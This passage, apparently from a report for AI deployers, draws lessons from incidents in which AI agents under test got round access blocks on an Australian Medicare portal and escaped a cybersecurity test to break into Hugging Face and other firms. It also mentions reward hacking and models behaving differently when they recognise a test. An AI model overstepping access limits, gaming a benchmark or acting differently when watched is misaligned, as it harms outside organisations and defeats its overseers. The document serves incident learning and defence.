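Few deployers will take part in a joint test, but news of an accident reaches almost all of them. It also comes with a named victim, a cost and somebody responsible, which a research paper usually lacks. If a paper reports that an agent ignored access restrictions in 2 per cent of trials, a manager at the home insurer may not see how that applies to insurance. But if a rival insurer's agent breaks into a builder's records while looking up repair prices, the manager will want to know whether the company's own agent could do the same, and who would pay.

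### How aviation learns from near misses

Suppose a pilot lines up with the wrong runway, notices in time and climbs away. The pilot can report this to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which is voluntary and confidential. Pilots have less reason to hide a mistake from NASA than from the regulator, because NASA doesn't license them. Analysts may find similar reports from the same airport and trace the confusion to the runway lights. If the airport changes the lights, pilots who never heard about the near miss are safer too.

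Learning from an incident can fail at detection, notification or investigation, or because nobody changes anything afterwards. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine reporting schemes in safety-critical industries, therefore treats follow-up as part of a scheme's design. With AI, detection may be the hardest step. A pilot who uses the wrong runway knows about it, but an AI agent can break into a system without its owner or its victim noticing.

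### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, was the victim of an AI agent it had not deployed. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), OpenAI had an internal agent research public spending on medicine as part of an evaluation. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of official emails and texts. When a portal that gives researchers aggregate Medicare statistics blocked some of the agent's requests, the agent found a way around the block. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the agent saw non-public statistics and internal file names, but that OpenAI found no evidence it had reached patient records.

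OpenAI discovered the break-in on 11 August, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. On 10 September it emailed a mailbox for security tip-offs from the public. Agency staff saw the email the next afternoon, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. They rated the impact as low. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September.

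Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government. OpenAI's email came 84 days after the break-in, which the company hadn't noticed for the first 54 days. It spent the other 30 "validating and investigating the facts", according to the explanation quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Even if OpenAI had sent the email the day it discovered the break-in, the flaw would have stayed open for nearly eight weeks. Services Australia could have closed it much sooner by detecting the intruder itself. Albanese said the government would also investigate why its systems had failed to do so, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

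Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He agreed that the agency might not have discovered the breach without the company's email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

The agency had received some warning. National auditors found in 2024 that its arrangements for managing cyber incidents were only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). By May 2026 a government advisory, Protective Security Policy Framework's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era*, had warned all agencies that advanced AI made old systems and known weaknesses more dangerous. The portal was an old system. An agency reading this advice might have expected a criminal rather than a developer's own test, but the defences against both are much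 the same. In October the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, described unintended actions by AI agents as a new threat, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*.

### What has changed since the break-in

Some of the changes that followed are complete, and others are only planned. The entries below for OpenAI rely on Kwon's testimony, as reported in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The order to review old systems comes from CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). The proposals for new laws come from Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which quotes the government's recommendations.

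| Change | Responsible | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the portal offline | Services Australia | Completed on 15 September |
| Monitor models in real time during tests | OpenAI | In place, according to OpenAI |
| Notify victims before the facts are complete | OpenAI | In place, according to OpenAI |
| Move the portal's data to a newer platform | Services Australia | Requested by the minister |
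| Review outdated systems | All departments | Ordered in late September |
| Create an AI safety regulator | Australian government | Announced; legislation planned for 2027 |
| Require developers to report incidents | Australian government | Under consideration; legislation planned for 2027 |
| Create a "failure to prevent" offence | Attorney-General's Department | Under consideration |

One public incident has tested OpenAI's changes. Shortly before the hearing, another OpenAI agent hacked a New South Wales government system. The company notified the state within 48 hours, much faster than in June, but its monitoring hadn't kept the agent out.

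The government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review, though the third is only to "consider" mandatory reporting. That recommendation covers "misaligned behaviour", so the researchers' term has reached Australian policy, at least in wording. Ordinary security practice explains the decision to take the portal offline, since staff would have done the same if a student had found the flaw.

### Tests that escaped

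OpenAI found the Medicare break-in while reviewing old test runs, which it began doing after a more serious incident in July. In that incident, its models got out of a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were looking for solutions to the benchmark, according to OpenAI's account in eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, which would make this a case of reward hacking that harmed another company.

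OpenAI confirmed the breach on 21 July and said about a week later that its models had also targeted three other companies. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that models under test had gained unauthorised access to three organisations, as The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* reported. On 6 August Meta disclosed that a misconfiguration during testing by the security firm Irregular had let a Meta model reach the internet and exploit a weakness in an outside service.

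Deployers can make the same kind of mistake. Suppose the payroll company tests its assistant with fifty emails containing malicious instructions while the assistant is connected to the real payroll. If the model follows one of them, the test redirects somebody's salary. The company should use a copy of the system with invented employees, and check that the copy can't reach the real one. Meta's case suggests that a company should make this check even when it hires specialists to run the test.

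### How deployers responded

There is little public evidence of how deployers reacted. The closest to a measurement is VentureBeat's finding that support for letting agents change live systems without human review fell between July and August. The disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta came at about that time and may have contributed, but respondents also had failures of their own to worry about.

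Official advice to deployers is easier to find, though it doesn't show that anyone has followed it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* recommends that organisations make a named executive accountable for the risks of their own AI and tolerate brief outages so that staff can fix weaknesses quickly.

A deployer could apply the Medicare case to its own agents first. If the home insurer has an agent that collects repair prices from builders' websites, it could restrict the agent to 200 approved sites and give it no passwords. It could also record each time a page denies the agent access, and alert staff if the agent then gets into that page. This would be cheaper than searching for break-ins months later. OpenAI said in the autumn that it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for such incidents.

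The insurer's contract could require its supplier to report any serious incident involving the same model, even one that didn't affect the insurer. OpenAI says it has told more than 100 organisations about incidents, but an unaffected customer using the same model may have had to rely on the news.

Someone at the insurer also needs the authority to suspend the agent. Services Australia could manage without a statistics portal for a while, but suspension will be harder for the insurer if it has dismissed the staff who used to collect prices. The insurer should decide in advance who would collect them during a suspension.

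### Reporting schemes and databases

Laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". Legal researchers at LawAI think it "far from clear" that the Hugging Face breach triggered any of these laws. California officials said the breach fell below their state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief published in September 2026. OpenAI did notify the EU, but the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation or regular sharing of lessons between developers.

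GovAI recommends extending the duty to near misses and to incidents during training and testing. The army depot shows why near misses matter. While its mechanics still inspected the trucks, it could expect one dangerous truck to leave every five years and one fatal crash a century, so it would learn almost nothing from its own accidents. If 100 such depots shared their reports, they would have about one crash a year to learn from, or about 20 cases a year if they also reported dangerous trucks that didn't crash.

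People disagree about how to treat companies that report incidents. GovAI wants governments to try a *safe harbour*, which would give some protection to developers that report early and candidly. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, whom Bot Mutiny quotes from the Guardian, wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable, because fines hardly hurt such rich companies. These proposals conflict. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by searching its own records, and a company that expects to be prosecuted for what it finds has a reason not to search. A law could reduce this conflict by protecting prompt reports and punishing concealment.

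Any of these rules would mainly inform governments. Deployers might get more from the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which a coalition of more than 120 organisations proposed in August 2026. SAFE was still a draft open for comment that month. Members would have to disclose certain mishaps with agents and preserve detailed records, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). The Linux Foundation cites NASA's aviation scheme as an example of the approach (*SAFE Working Group*). The largest developers had already agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, although Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how they used the agreement.

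Anyone can already consult the AI Incident Database, which had recorded nearly 1,700 incidents by September 2026. One recent entry concerns a former California police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing. That case would interest a police force, but a depot commander looking for errors in summaries would have to search through many unrelated cases like it. The depot's own failures would probably never appear in the database, because a summary that omits a brake fault won't make the news unless a vehicle crashes and someone traces the crash to the summary.

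There seem to be no published figures on how many deployers use incident databases or take part in reporting schemes. Incident records reach some deployers indirectly through OWASP's 2026 list, which ranks dangers based partly on several thousand of these records.

### What governments keep secret

Australia published its review's recommendations but not the findings or the report itself, so another agency with an old portal can't use the review to learn why Services Australia missed the intruder. In September, Services Australia's security chief had planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement. Some secrecy is sensible while a flaw is unfixed, because details help attackers. But the portal went offline eight weeks before the recommendations came out in November, so that reason was weaker by then unless other systems had the same flaw.

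The US government has been at least as secretive. On 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI confirmed the Hugging Face breach, White House officials reportedly met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta to discuss voluntary security reviews of new models before release. The reviews would cover only "closed" models, which their developers control tightly, so a deployer that downloads an open model would get no protection from them.

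The companies also had contracts to protect and were pitching ideas to keep federal work going while lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" approach, according to Tucker (2026) in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*. The Pentagon has a direct interest in the outcome because GenAI.mil offers models from both Google and OpenAI.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. A commentator in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that there isn't much to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. He also thinks the government may reasonably keep private what it learns about cyber offence and defence.

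If the tests stay secret, deployers have to trust the testers. In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to report informally to the White House, which raised concerns about their independence (PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026)). The centre, formerly called CAISI and now renamed to include "Super Intelligence", had agreed to help federal agencies test models before using them. According to eWeek, Britain's government was considering a legal requirement to test models before release but had not announced one.

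### Blame and short memories

Changing supplier after an incident doesn't repair the flaw that the agent used. If a department had switched from OpenAI to Anthropic, the Medicare portal would still have had a flaw that any agent or criminal could use. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of the country's government websites, but its models had broken into other organisations during tests.

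The attention an incident gets doesn't closely match the harm it does, either. In 2024 a breach at MediSecure, an Australian electronic prescription service, exposed the personal and health information of about 12.9 million people and forced the company into administration. The Medicare break-in exposed no known personal details, and Albanese called it "minor" in terms of privacy. It still led to plans for a new regulator, largely because it may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Deployers may take less notice of the next such case, even if it does more damage, because it will be less novel.

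Deployers can retain a lesson after the news coverage ends by turning it into a test. The home insurer could build a dummy price website that blocks access to some pages, and try each new model on it before release. Staff running the test in three years wouldn't need to remember the Medicare case. They would need to keep the dummy site realistic, because a model that recognises it as a test may respect a block there but ignore one on a builder's real website.
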